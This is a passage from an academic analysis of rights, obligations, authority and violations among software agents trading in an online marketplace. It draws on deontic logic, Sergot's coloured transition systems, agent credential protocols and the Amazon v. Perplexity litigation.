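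Cristiano Castelfranchi, who helped develop the idea of commitments between agents, holds that the creditor must accept a commitment before it holds. Otherwise an agent could threaten somebody by committing to harm them. Singh replies that the threatened agent can ignore the commitment or release the debtor from it. Requiring acceptance would also leave the period between an offer and its acceptance undefined. If b keeps an offer open until noon, b is already committed at ten o'clock to sell if a accepts.

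Singh's account also separates what an agent has promised from what it intends to do. An airline with a 100-seat aircraft may sell 120 tickets because it expects some passengers to miss the flight. It is committed to all 120 passengers, although it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. If everyone turns up, it violates 20 commitments and must pay compensation. Under Norman and colleagues' definition, the airline could not be bound to carry all 120, because it does not do so in any possible future. The seller who sells one cello to two buyers is in the same position. Under Singh's account, both buyers have a claim, and at least one can complain.

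### Which suits the sale better?

Commitments suit the sale better, mainly because they still make sense after something goes wrong. If the goods have not arrived by the end of day 5, the marketplace can look up C(b, a, *paid*, *delivered*), see that a has paid, and record a violation by b against a. The agreement in Norman and colleagues' language contains neither the violation nor the creditor.

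Their language can also make delivery depend on payment, so the advantage does not come from conditions. Singh's account is incomplete, because his 1999 paper omits time for simplicity and leaves a formal semantics to later research. Chesani et al. (2013) observed that commitments had still not come into wide use after more than a decade of research. They blamed shortcomings in the existing languages and proposed one that can reason about data and measured time.

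A marketplace also has to choose among life cycles. In *Commitments and Interaction Norms in Organisations*, Dastani, van der Torre and Yorke-Smith therefore write a life cycle as an explicit set of norms that an organisation can monitor and enforce. These norms determine, for example, whether b may satisfy its commitment before a has paid, and whether a delivery exactly at the deadline is late.

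The two agents may also disagree about which commitments exist. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, describe a buyer who believes that a bookseller is committed to sending a book, while the seller has no such commitment. They point out that this can happen even to well-designed and well-behaved agents. In the marketplace, if m kept a shared record, both agents would see the same commitments.

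Singh translates Hohfeld's terms into commitments, with uneven results. A claim is a commitment seen from the creditor's side, which works well. A power becomes a commitment by the group to change someone's legal relations on request. Under this definition, if m ignored a's acceptance of an offer, a would have a complaint against m but no agreement with b. The printed formula for immunity appears to contain a mistake, because it denies a power to the protected agent rather than to the other party.

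The best recent evidence for an explicit life cycle comes from language-model agents. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) had agents delegate tasks to one another through commitments. An agent that receives a request has no duty to carry it out until it agrees. The delegating agent also has a duty, which Singh does not include, to monitor the work and intervene if it fails. They tested the system on tasks with deliberately introduced failures and divided the necessary tools among the agents so that none could finish a task alone.

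With GPT-5.4, the full system scored 72.8 for task performance and 82.8 for responsibility, a measure that combines reporting failures, reacting to them, overcoming them and completing the task. Without the life cycle, the scores fell to 56.6 and 47.8. Removing only the delegating agent's explicit responsibility lowered them to 60.4 and 68.5. But the agents all shared a mission, so the experiment does not show how well commitments work between a buyer and a seller with competing interests.

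The drop after removing the delegating agent's duties suggests that the debtor should not be the only party with duties under a commitment. The parties to the sale can add Norman and colleagues' rule against destroying preconditions as a further commitment. Agent a would commit to b not to obstruct the delivery. For the inspection, b would commit to a to leave the camera connected and to switch it on when a asks. Agent a would remain free not to look, as in the interest-group example, but the marketplace could record a violation if b left the camera off after a asked.

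## Acting for an owner: whose rights and whose duties?

The formula O_{a→b} E_a *paid* refers to two programs, but Ada owns the money and Ben owns the goods. If day 3 passes without payment, Ben may have a claim against Ada, her agent a, or both, depending on how the marketplace or a court attributes a program's actions.

### Three models of attribution

On the tool model, whatever a does is Ada's own act, just as a letter typed on her typewriter is her letter. O_{a→b} E_a *paid* is then shorthand for O_{Ada→Ben} E_Ada *paid*. Ben's debtor is therefore someone with money, and Ada cannot blame her software. Judge Smith (2026) took this view of a shopping agent in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, writing for a US appeals court that the program is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, likewise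 treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

But unlike a typewriter, agent a chooses what to write. If agent a misreads a price and agrees to pay 1,300 euros instead of 130, the tool model treats this as Ada's own promise, as though she had typed the figure herself. The model also assumes the tool has one user, but many agents run partly on the servers of the company that built them. That company may direct every step, so agent a could be its tool as well as Ada's.

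On the representative model, a acts for Ada as a human buyer would. Its acts bind her if they fall within its mandate, but normally not if they exceed it. Ada can therefore limit her risk, and Ben still has a claim against a person. But human representatives also have duties of their own. Under section 179 of the German Civil Code, for instance, someone who contracts without authority generally owes the other party performance or damages, neither of which a program with no assets can provide.

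That objection concerns liability, but a representative mainly needs a power. Section 165 of the same code allows people with limited legal capacity to represent others. A program could have the power to change Ada's rights and duties without having any of its own, which is the reverse of the position of Markovich's young child, who has claims but cannot enforce them.

On the bearer model, a itself owes the payment, which is the literal reading of the formula. This may be convenient for an operator, who can identify and suspend a program immediately, while tracing its owner could take days. The operator could also require each agent to put down a deposit, and deduct fines from that. Roman law had a similar arrangement, in which a master gave a slave a fund to trade with and was liable on the slave's contracts up to the value of the fund.

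The bearer model is dangerous for creditors if it replaces the owner's liability. Ada could provide her agent a with a deposit of 10 euros and have it order goods worth 10,000 euros from Ben. If a failed to pay, Ben would get 10 euros, and Ada would owe him nothing. A marketplace can avoid this by using the bearer model only for its own fines and suspensions, and the representative model for the duties of paying the price and delivering the goods.

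### Statutes on contracts made by programs

Legislators in several places have ruled out the argument that Ben has no contract because he was asleep when b made it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract by interacting even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Article 12 of the United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts (2005) contains a similar rule.

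These rules do not determine when a program's act counts as its owner's. The US federal statute on electronic signatures (2000) protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It leaves the test for attribution to other law.

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting that does supply a test. The parties can agree on a procedure for attribution, and otherwise an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party also may not rely on an action that the owner could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the owner did not expect it. If b had advertised the goods at 130 euros, Ben could hardly rely on a's promise to pay 1,300. But the model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

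### Representation, authority and instructions

Jonathan Gelati, Antonino Rotolo, Giovanni Sartor and Guido Governatori analysed representation formally in 2004. They started from declarative power, the capacity to create duties, permissions or powers for other agents by proclaiming them. Ada uses this power when she announces that agent a may buy in her name. They then distinguished representation, the capacity to act in somebody's name, from the duty to do what that person has requested.

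They called this duty a mandate. But "mandate" more often means the authorisation itself, so "instruction" is a clearer name for what creates the duty. An authorisation confers a power on a, while an instruction imposes on it a duty to Ada, and Ada can give either without the other. She might authorise a to spend 100 euros and privately instruct it to spend no more than 80. If a then pays 90 euros, the purchase still binds her, even though a has disobeyed her instruction.

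Jones and Sergot's "counts as" connective can express the authorisation. Let Auth(Ada, a, A) mean that Ada has authorised a to see to A in her name. The marketplace m then needs this rule:

Auth(Ada, a, A) ∧ E_a A ⇒_m E_Ada A

As before, *sent* means that an acceptance of b's offer reaches m before noon. Let *sold* mean that Ada and Ben have a contract of sale, and suppose that b made its offer within Ben's mandate. Two further rules connect the acceptance to the owners' duties:

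E_Ada *sent* ⇒_m E_Ada *sold*

*sold* ⇒_m (O_{Ada→Ben} E_Ada *paid* ∧ O_{Ben→Ada} E_Ben *delivered*)

If Ada has authorised a to accept the offer, the derivation goes as follows.

1. Auth(Ada, a, *sent*) and E_a *sent* are true.
2. D_m E_Ada *sent*, by the rule of representation.
3. D_m E_Ada *sold*, because the second rule is also a constraint within m.
4. D_m *sold*, because whatever Ada officially sees to is officially the case.
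5. D_m (O_{Ada→Ben} E_Ada *paid* ∧ O_{Ben→Ada} E_Ben *delivered*), by the third rule.

Line 2 means only that Ada's acceptance is official in m. She may have been asleep when agent a sent the message, so E_Ada *sent* need not be true outside the institution. Like Dong and Roy's parking officer, agent a has the power to change a relation between two other parties.

### Acting through somebody else

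Ada's duty, O_{Ada→Ben} E_Ada *paid*, does not specify whether she has to make the payment herself, because Sergot's E leaves the means open. In the 1990s Filipe Santos, Andrew Jones and José Carmo developed logics with two operators, one for direct action and one that also covers acting through others. If E now stands for direct action only and G for action of either kind, the logic contains two principles:

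E_x A → G_x A

G_x G_y A → G_x A

Under the first, whoever does something directly has done it. Under the second, anyone who gets another agent to do something has also done it, at least indirectly. If Ada has agent a pay Ben, then G_Ada G_a *paid* is true, and G_Ada *paid* follows.

The operator of m can now choose between two kinds of duty. Under O_{Ada→Ben} G_Ada *paid*, Ada can pay through her agent a, her bank or a friend. A rule that she must personally confirm every purchase above 500 euros needs E_Ada instead, because she would not satisfy it if her agent clicked the button for her.

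Indirect action differs from representation, because indirect action depends on what Ada brings about, while representation depends on what m recognises. Suppose Ada posts a false tip that leads a rival's agent c to buy Ben's unsold stock. She has indirectly brought about the purchase, but c's owner has to pay for it. Conversely, a might bind Ada to a purchase that she did nothing to bring about.

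### When a stays within its mandate

If Ada has authorised a to accept offers of up to 100 euros and to make the payment, then after the sale at 100 euros she owes Ben the money by day 3, and Ben owes her the goods by day 5. On the representative model, a and b owe each other nothing under the contract. If a's server fails on day 2, Ada still owes the money and has to pay by other means. On the bearer model, Ben would be left with a claim against a program that no longer runs.

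The mandate has to cover each act separately. Suppose b asks on day 4 for two more days, and a agrees. If Ada authorised a to buy and pay but not to grant extensions, a's message does not release Ben, and he still owes her the goods by day 5.

### When a exceeds its mandate but seems authorised

Suppose instead that b asks for 130 euros and a accepts, although Ada has authorised purchases only up to 100. The rule of representation does not apply. But Ada has paid for three earlier purchases above 100 euros that a made from b, so b has good reason to think that a can make a fourth.

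Lawyers call this apparent authority. The Restatement requires the other party's belief to be reasonable and traceable to the conduct of the person represented. In symbols, let App(Ada, b, a, A) mean that Ada's conduct gives b reasonable grounds to believe she has authorised a to see to A. The operator can then add:

App(Ada, b, a, A) ∧ E_a A ⇒_m E_Ada A

Under this rule, Ada owes Ben 130 euros and Ben owes her the goods. If agent a can bear duties, it has breached one to Ada, like the buyer in Dong and Roy's 600-euro purchase. In practice, Ada would have to seek a remedy from the company that built a, and her success would depend on her contract with that company.

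The belief must come from Ada's conduct because otherwise agent a could enlarge its own mandate. It could bind her to any price by writing to b that she had approved it.

If Ada had given b no such grounds, neither owner would owe the other anything, even if Ben had already packed the goods. Ada could still adopt the purchase afterwards, so she could wait and, at Ben's expense, adopt it if the goods became more valuable or reject it if they became less valuable. The operator can remove this advantage by letting Ben withdraw at any time before Ada decides.

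### When obeying Ada breaches a duty to Ben

On day 2 a finds a cheaper seller, and Ada instructs it not to pay Ben. Agent a obeys. On the tool and representative models, Ada has breached her duty to Ben, and a owes Ben nothing because the contract is between the owners. On the bearer model, a has two duties:

O_{a→Ben} E_a *paid*

O_{a→Ada} ¬E_a *paid*

Agent a cannot fulfil both duties. As with the cello sold twice, Lindahl's system rules out this pair of duties, while Markovich's models preserve both Ben's claim and Ada's. But the programmer still has to decide which duty a should breach.

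Suppose that Ada goes further and instructs agent a to send agent b a forged receipt. Ben has a claim, independent of the sale, that nobody deceive him. Only he can waive it, so Ada's instruction excuses no one. If a human representative sent the receipt, both the representative and Ada would wrong Ben. If a cannot bear duties, Ben's claim is against Ada alone, unless the company that built a contributed to the deception.

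A designer could specify that an instruction creates a duty for agent a only if following it would breach no duty to a third party. Agent a would then have no duty to send the forged receipt, but it would also have no duty to withhold the payment. If it also treated Ben's claim as binding, it would pay him against Ada's will, perhaps after his storeroom had flooded, and Ada could no longer choose to break the contract and pay compensation. A narrower exception seems better, covering deception and similar wrongs but not breach of contract. Ada could then have agent a withhold the money, and she would be answerable to Ben for the breach.

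### When Ada authorises what the marketplace forbids

Suppose that m's terms of use, which Ada accepted when she opened her account, forbid customers to let unapproved programs operate their accounts. Ada lets a log in anyway. With *auto* for "an unapproved program operates Ada's account", the terms give her this duty:

O_{Ada→m} ¬G_Ada *auto*

By authorising a, Ada gives it a liberty towards herself. This does not change her duty to m, because the claim belongs to the operator and only the operator can waive it. She breaches the duty as soon as a logs in. Using G matters here because a term that covered only her direct acts would arguably leave her free to act through others. Ada's authorisation also gives her no claim that m admit a, so the operator may block it.

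If a then buys Ben's goods and m's terms only forbid such purchases, the sale stands. Ada owes Ben the money, Ben owes her the goods, and she owes m whatever the terms prescribe for the breach. If the terms also make the purchase void, Ada and Ben owe each other nothing under the contract. The company that built a has not agreed to m's terms, so any duty it owes the operator must come from its own promise or from general law.

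### Amazon and Perplexity

US courts have been dealing with a dispute of this type since November 2025. Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Smith, Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user sends the assistant to Amazon's store, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Comet did not send the short identifying text that would have let Amazon detect the AI agent and block it.

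In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) asserted that Perplexity had earlier agreed to keep AI agents out of the store unless the companies reached terms. Amazon sued a few days later, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

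In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The appeals court suspended the order and then set it aside on 4 August. The federal computer-fraud statute applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. On the facts before the court, the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. Smith warned that Amazon's reading could expose customers themselves to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

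The court found that Perplexity was unlikely to have accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not reach the question of authorisation or decide whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. It also left open whether Perplexity might exercise enough control over the assistant on other facts, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. So a customer who sends Comet to the store may breach a contractual duty to Amazon even if Perplexity breaches no duty under the computer-fraud statute. If Perplexity did make the promise described in Amazon's letter, it may also have its own contractual duty.

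On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Amazon then relied more heavily on contracts. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and notified customers that the agent violated conditions they had accepted. An Amazon spokesperson said that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

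The suit continues. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about conduct by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In early December she dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

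The spokesperson's two demands are separate norms. An agent could identify itself and still refuse to leave, or stay away from a store without ever identifying itself. But the norms interact, because a store can more easily exclude an agent that identifies itself. A company whose agent is unwelcome therefore has a reason to hide the agent's identity.

### Letting the counterparty check the mandate

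Ben's agent would avoid many problems with excessive purchases if it could read a's mandate before accepting an order. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 aim to make this possible. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates establishing who acts for whom from limiting how much authority the agent receives.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a scheme that lets a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the agent has permission for specific actions. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a signed credential in more detail. Software on the owner's side checks the owner's identity biometrically, then signs the credential with the owner's private key. The credential identifies the agent, the user and the task, and states a security level and the scope and duration of the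 authorisation.

Payment companies and AI developers have also published protocols, which *Provable Authority* (2026) compares. Visa's protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and one from OpenAI and Stripe standardises checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further by recording the user's authorisation in a signed mandate tied to the transaction's contents. If a seller raised the amount from 100 to 120 euros, the mandate would no longer match. Later work adds a check that each mandate is used only once.

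In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the service that receives a request checks, among other things, that the credential is still valid, that the mandate has not expired and that it permits the action. If agent *a* hands part of its task to another agent, the new mandate may cover only services and actions that *a*'s own mandate covers, and it may not last longer. This rule falls between Norman and colleagues' automatic delegation and a complete ban on delegation.

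The proposals mostly describe permissions, but b has to determine whether a has a power. The table shows what Ada and Ben's marketplace would record under each proposal.

| Proposal | Hohfeldian relation it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Authenticated Delegation* | a's liberty, towards Ada, to take the listed actions | whether those actions bind Ada |
| *Binding Agent ID* | the same liberty, limited to a task and a period | Ben's claim if a exceeds the scope |
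| Agent Payments Protocol | an exercise of Ada's power to commit herself to a particular payment | Ben's duty to deliver |
| *Agent Authenticator* | a's liberty to act, and the power to withdraw it | the effect of withdrawal on earlier sales |
| *Provable Authority* | a's power to bind Ada, reduced as a uses it | a's duty to follow Ada's private instructions |

Checking each mandate separately cannot enforce a total limit. Suppose Ada authorises agent a to spend 500 euros a day, and a orders goods worth 300 euros in each of two marketplaces at the same time. Each marketplace finds a valid mandate with enough money left, but the two orders together exceed the limit. The same could happen if a gave two other agents 300 euros each to spend, because each sum is below a's own limit. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the amount against the total before issuing a credential that works for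 one transaction. The second marketplace would then find only 200 euros available.

A visible limit also changes who bears the loss when agent a overspends. Suppose Ada's credential limits a to 100 euros, and b accepts an order for 130 without reading the credential. Unless Ada's other conduct suggests that she approved the price, b cannot reasonably believe that she did, and Ben has no claim against her. But the credential does not help Ada if a spends less than 100 euros on the wrong goods, because b could reasonably treat the order as hers.

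Withdrawing a mandate can also change whom an agent's actions bind. Suppose Ada and her sister both authorise agent a to use a shared storage account. VERA, a system described in the survey, keeps a shared agent's access active as long as one independent authorisation remains. If Ada withdraws hers, a can still use the account, but anything it buys from then on should bind only her sister. Each order therefore has to state for whom a is acting, because a record of a's access does not show this.

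Ada might also revoke agent a's mandate after a has used it, for example five minutes after a accepts b's offer. *Agent Authenticator* lists expiry, an administrator's decision and failed security checks among the grounds for revoking a credential, and any of these could occur between acceptance and delivery. If revocation undid earlier acts, Ada could escape any purchase she regretted by cancelling a's credential. The marketplace therefore needs a rule that revocation ends a's power only for later acts, which gives Ben an immunity against losing the sale he has already made.

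## Violations: what counts as one, and who committed it?

Suppose that day 5 ends, Ada has paid, and the goods have not arrived. The marketplace operator can see that the sale has gone wrong, but this does not show that Ben's agent b broke a norm or that anybody wronged Ada. The word "violation" can mean three different things:

- A system violation is a state of the marketplace, or a step from one state to another, that the operator regards as unacceptable.
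- An agent violation is conduct by which an agent departs from a norm that applies to it.
- A directed violation is the failure of something that one party owes another, which wrongs the counterparty.

Each kind of violation can occur without the others. Suppose the operator considers it unacceptable for a paying buyer to have neither goods nor a refund after day 5. A flood ruins Ben's goods on day 4, and the contract then gives b until day 8 to return the money. On day 6 there is a system violation because the marketplace is in an unacceptable state, but b has broken no norm and a has no complaint.

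An operator might limit agent a to ten purchases an hour and make this limit an obligation owed to nobody. If a then makes an eleventh purchase within the hour and every seller gets paid, an agent violation occurs without any other kind of violation.

A directed violation can occur even when an agent has done everything the norms for its own conduct require. Suppose b promised that the goods would arrive gift-wrapped, and those norms require b to wrap them and give them to a courier by day 4. It does both, but the courier tears the paper off. The goods arrive on time, but a has not received what b owed. Since b can control only the wrapping and the handover, the operator has reason to record what b must do separately from what b must answer for, though one could object that the promise was itself a norm for b, which b has now broken.

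Lindahl's axiom that every wrong means "something bad has occurred" fits the gift-wrapping case only if "something bad" covers more than system violations.

### Colouring states and steps

*Agent strands in the action language nC+* (2008), by Robert Craven and Marek Sergot, presents a model that separates system violations from agent violations. The model is a transition system, which is a set of states with possible steps between them. Each step contains everything the agents and their environment do at the same time. The designer colours each state and each step green if it is acceptable and red if it is not. A green step from a green state must lead to a green state, so any step from a green state to a red one must be red.

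The model also gives each agent's part in a step, called its strand, its own colour. Sergot (2008) explains in *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* that the two colourings need different norms because system norms express the designer's view of the whole, while an agent's norms have to guide that agent and so can refer only to what it can perceive and do. A designer can describe the actions and norms of such a system in the language nC+, and a program then generates the coloured states and steps.

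For a small example, suppose that Ben shares his storeroom with another seller, whose agent is d. After the flood, the marketplace requires somebody to watch the storeroom's water alarm at all times. Agents b and d can each log in to the alarm or log out. Both can log out at once, but the alarm accepts only one new log-in per step. The system norm is that a state in which nobody is watching is red. Each agent has two norms of its own:

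- Log out only if the other agent is watching when the step begins.
- If nobody is watching, log in.

The table shows the possible steps. It omits the four that begin with only d watching, because they mirror those that begin with only b watching.

| Watching before | What happens | Watching after | System | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | no change | both | green | green | green |
| both | b logs out | d | green | green | green |
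| both | d logs out | b | green | green | green |
| both | both log out | nobody | red | green | green |
| b | no change | b | green | green | green |
| b | d logs in | both | green | green | green |
| b | b logs out | nobody | red | red | green |
| b | b logs out, d logs in | d | red | red | green |
| nobody | b logs in | b | red | green | red |
| nobody | d logs in | d | red | red | green |
| nobody | nobody logs in | nobody | red | red | red |

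The system column follows an optional rule that Sergot calls local-global coherence, under which a whole step is red if any agent's part in it is red. If an operator adopts this rule, every agent violation is also a system violation.

When b logs out while it is the only one watching, its part is red even if d logs in at the same moment. If an agent acts the same way in two steps from the same state, Sergot requires its part to have the same colour in both. He calls this the absence of "moral luck". In his example, someone fires a loaded gun at a person, who may or may not die. A designer may colour the step red for the system only if the person dies, but the shooter's part must have the same colour in both cases. Sergot offers this as a practical requirement, not a principle of ethics, because a norm can guide an agent only through what the agent controls.

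Neither colouring records to whom anything is owed. The operator could add a colour for each ordered pair of parties, much as Markovich's models specify acceptable outcomes for each pair. These colours should not have to satisfy the rule about luck, because a claim may concern a result. For example, whether b has given what it owed to a depends partly on the courier.

### When every agent keeps its norms

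Suppose agents b and d are both watching the alarm. Each sees that the other is watching, and both log out at the same moment. The alarm is then unwatched, even though both agents have kept their norms.

Sergot's example has two male agents and one female agent in two rooms, with a doorway that only one agent can use at a time. The system norm is that a male and a female must not be alone together in a room. The agents' own norms apply only after this has happened. Males must then go to the left-hand room and females to the right-hand one. If all three agents are in one room and a male leaves, he breaks no norm of his own, but the remaining male and female are now alone together, which violates the system norm.

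In the storeroom, the operator could prevent the failure by setting the alarm to process log-outs one at a time. The second agent to try would then see that the other had logged out, and its own norm would require it to stay. Forbidding all log-outs would also work, but both agents would then have to watch permanently when one is enough.

### When no agent can avoid the violation

Once nobody is watching, both agents have a duty to log in, but the alarm will accept only one of them. Sergot calls a breach unavoidable if the agent would have broken its norm whatever it did, given what everyone else did. If the agent could have complied while everyone else acted the same, he calls its conduct sub-standard. When b logs in, d's breach is unavoidable. If neither logs in, the conduct of both is sub-standard, since each could have logged in while the other stayed out.

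Under the coherence rule, the marketplace also has no green step, because every step from this state includes somebody's breach. The violation cannot be avoided even if b and d cooperate. An operator may prefer to drop the rule here, since the marketplace needs a step in which one of them logs in.

Sergot argues that a norm is not necessarily badly written just because an agent cannot obey it. When agents act independently and cannot predict one another, it is impractical to write norms for every combination of their actions. This is a good reason to tolerate some conflicts, but not this one, which the operator could have foreseen. In Sergot's second version of the rooms example, only the two agents who are alone together have a duty to move, and the conflict disappears. The operator could similarly require only b to log in when nobody is watching, but then d would have no duty to replace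 b if b crashed.

Sergot also ran a model checker, a program that examines every state and step, on the first version of the rooms example. He found that if the male agents always comply when they can, the female agent does too. He attributes this to the simplicity of the example, but it shows that other agents' behaviour can sometimes force an agent to comply without any sanction.

### Breach and responsibility for the outcome

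An agent that breaks a norm is not necessarily responsible for what happens next. To test whether an agent is responsible for some property φ of a step, such as "nobody is watching afterwards", Sergot compares the step that occurred with the other steps possible from the same state.

- [x]φ: φ is true of every possible step in which x acts as it actually did.
- [−x]φ: φ is true of every possible step in which everyone except x acts as they actually did.
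- [alt]φ: φ is true of every possible step from that state.

He then defines two senses in which x "brings about" φ:

E_x φ =def [x]φ ∧ ¬[alt]φ

E⁺_x φ =def [x]φ ∧ ¬[−x]φ

Both E_x and E⁺_x require that x's conduct guarantees φ. E_x adds only that φ was not inevitable, while E⁺_x adds that φ might have been false if x had acted differently and everyone else had acted the same, which makes x solely responsible. Neither requires intention or knowledge.

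Sergot illustrates the difference with two agents pushing against a spring-loaded door, each strong enough to keep it shut alone. E is true of both agents and E⁺ of neither, because the door would have stayed shut if only one of them had stopped pushing. Suppose this is the door to Ben's storeroom and the operator forbids blocking it. The agents could have prevented the violation only if both had stopped, so an operator who asked only whether the door would have opened without a particular agent would excuse them both.

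The definitions give a less satisfying answer when b logs out while it is the only one watching.

1. The step is red whether or not d logs in, because b has broken its norm in either case.
2. If b had stayed and d had acted the same, the step would have been green.
3. By lines 1 and 2, b is solely responsible for the fact that the step is a violation.
4. But b's logging out does not guarantee that nobody is watching afterwards, because d could have logged in at that moment.
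5. By line 4, b did not bring it about, in either sense, that nobody is watching.

Under the definitions, b is not to blame for the unwatched alarm, because d might have intervened, even though d had no duty to. Most people would still blame b. In the rooms example, the male agent who leaves is solely responsible for the forbidden state, because nobody can follow him through the narrow doorway. Without that restriction, Sergot finds it far from clear who acted wrongly.

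It would also help to ask whether the result would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. The answer is yes for agent b, but also for d, which could have logged in, though only b broke a norm. When both agents log out together, both affect the outcome and neither breaks a norm. The operator therefore needs to record both which agents broke a norm and which ones affected the outcome.

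Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, discusses a similar case in which two agents stand at either end of a table with a vase on it. One agent lifts its end, the other does not, and the vase falls and breaks. Neither agent's conduct alone guaranteed this, because the table would have stayed level if both had lifted or both had done nothing, but their conduct together did. The plain extension of E to groups covers the case, but Sergot does not regard it as a useful account of collective agency. One difficulty is that the group still counts as having broken the vase if a bystander is added to it. Sergot (2010), in *Norms, Action and Agency in Multi-agent Systems*, says that there are several forms of collective agency and that a group may bring something about inadvertently.

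### Obligations on several agents together

The requirement to watch the alarm might be a duty of b and d together. With W for "somebody is watching the alarm", it would read

O(E_b W ∨ E_d W)

where E has its earlier meaning, "sees to it that". Like the duty to confirm a delivery, this falls on the two agents together but on neither alone. It also differs from O W, which b and d would satisfy even if a third agent did the watching.

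If neither agent watches, the two together have violated the obligation, but the formula does not imply that b has violated anything, or that d has. The two norms that each agent received in the storeroom example are one way to divide the joint duty. Another is a rota, which would give each agent a duty it can check without looking at the other, but would leave the alarm unwatched whenever the agent on duty crashed.

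*Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2016) separates three roles that a norm for a single agent usually combines. Addressees are the agents the norm applies to, actors have to carry it out, and responsibles must ensure compliance and can face sanctions for a violation. If the law requires children under 16 to attend school, the children are addressees and actors, but their parents are responsible. If a removal company has to move a piano and hires specialists to do it, the company is the addressee and the responsible party, and the specialists are the actors.

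The duty to act and responsibility for a violation can each fall on every member, on a representative, or on the group as a whole, which gives nine combinations. Aldewereld and colleagues describe a norm under which each child must clean his or her own table, and the whole class misses the morning break if one child does not. Under another, a secretary takes the minutes of a meeting and the chairman answers for their accuracy. Aldewereld and colleagues also distinguish actions that members can perform separately, such as submitting reviews before a deadline, from actions they must coordinate, such as lifting a table.

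For the alarm, b and d are the addressees, but only one of them has to be the actor at any time. The operator still has to decide who answers for a failure. If it holds the group responsible, both agents face a fine when they log out at the same moment, although neither broke a norm. This may be sensible if they can exchange messages, since it gives them a reason to arrange a handover, but it is hard to justify if they can't. The operator could instead name b as the representative, who answers for the alarm even when d is supposed to be watching. But b would then need some power over d, such as the power to assign shifts.

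Aldewereld and colleagues do not deal explicitly with counterparties. Their norms regulate a class of addressees, not the relation between two parties. The operator would have to add a fourth role for whoever can complain about the unwatched alarm, perhaps every buyer with goods in the storeroom. Whether the agent or its owner pays the fine depends on the model of attribution, as with Ada's debt.

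### The withheld address

Suppose that b delivers late because a did not send Ada's address. If one treats the whole period up to the deadline as a single step, there are three possibilities:

- a sends the address and b delivers on time.
- a sends the address and b does not deliver on time.
- a withholds the address and b cannot deliver on time.

In the third case, a does not send the address and b does not deliver. The lateness follows from either agent's conduct, since nobody can deliver without an address. The lateness was not inevitable, because a could have sent the address and b could have delivered. Both agents therefore brought it about, and neither is solely responsible. If b has the norm "deliver by day 5", b has unavoidably broken it.

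Sergot distinguishes three senses of the excuse "the others made me do it", where x is the agent making the excuse. In the weakest, x brought about the result, but the others' conduct made that result unavoidable. In a stronger sense, the others' conduct made it unavoidable that x would bring about the result. In the strongest, one particular agent brought it about that x brought about the result. Agent b can use the strongest version and name a, and in Sergot's logic it follows that a also brought about the late delivery.

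The answer changes if the model uses shorter steps. Suppose agent a fails to send the address in one step, and the deadline passes in the next. The lateness is inevitable by the second step, so by Sergot's definitions nobody brings it about then. Agent a is responsible because of the earlier step, where it alone brought it about that b had no address. The operator has to examine the whole sequence to find the responsible agent. Sergot mentions that colouring entire sequences would be more precise, but leaves this to future research.

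With shorter steps, b's norm is also defective, because once a has withheld the address, b breaks "deliver by day 5" whatever it or anyone else does. Sergot thinks that well-designed norms for an agent should never lead to such a state. The operator can repair the norm by changing it to "deliver by day 5 if you have received the address by day 4". Agent b then breaks no norm, although the late delivery can still be a system violation.

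The directed duty needs a similar condition, as it did when *a* gave a false address. Whether *a* wrongs *b* by withholding the address depends on the contract. If *a* promised to supply the address, *b* can complain, for example about the cost of storing the goods. If supplying the address is only a condition of delivery, *a* has lost its claim to delivery on day 5 but has not wronged *b*.

Suppose b also forgot to pack the goods, although one of its norms required it to do so by day 4. Then b committed a breach that it could have avoided, but the goods would not have arrived on time even if b had packed them.

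### The attempt that fails

Agent a has bid for the old cello and has a vested right to have its bid stay in the order book. A rival agent, c, asks the marketplace to delete the bid. Because c did not make the bid, the server rejects the request and the bid stays in the book.

Let F stand for "a's bid is in the order book". The part of a's right that forbids interference is ¬P E_c ¬F, meaning that c is not permitted to bring about ¬F. But E describes only successful action. If c tries to remove the bid and fails, E_c ¬F is false, and c has not done what the formula forbids. Yet Sergot cites Makinson's view that even unsuccessful interference may infringe a right.

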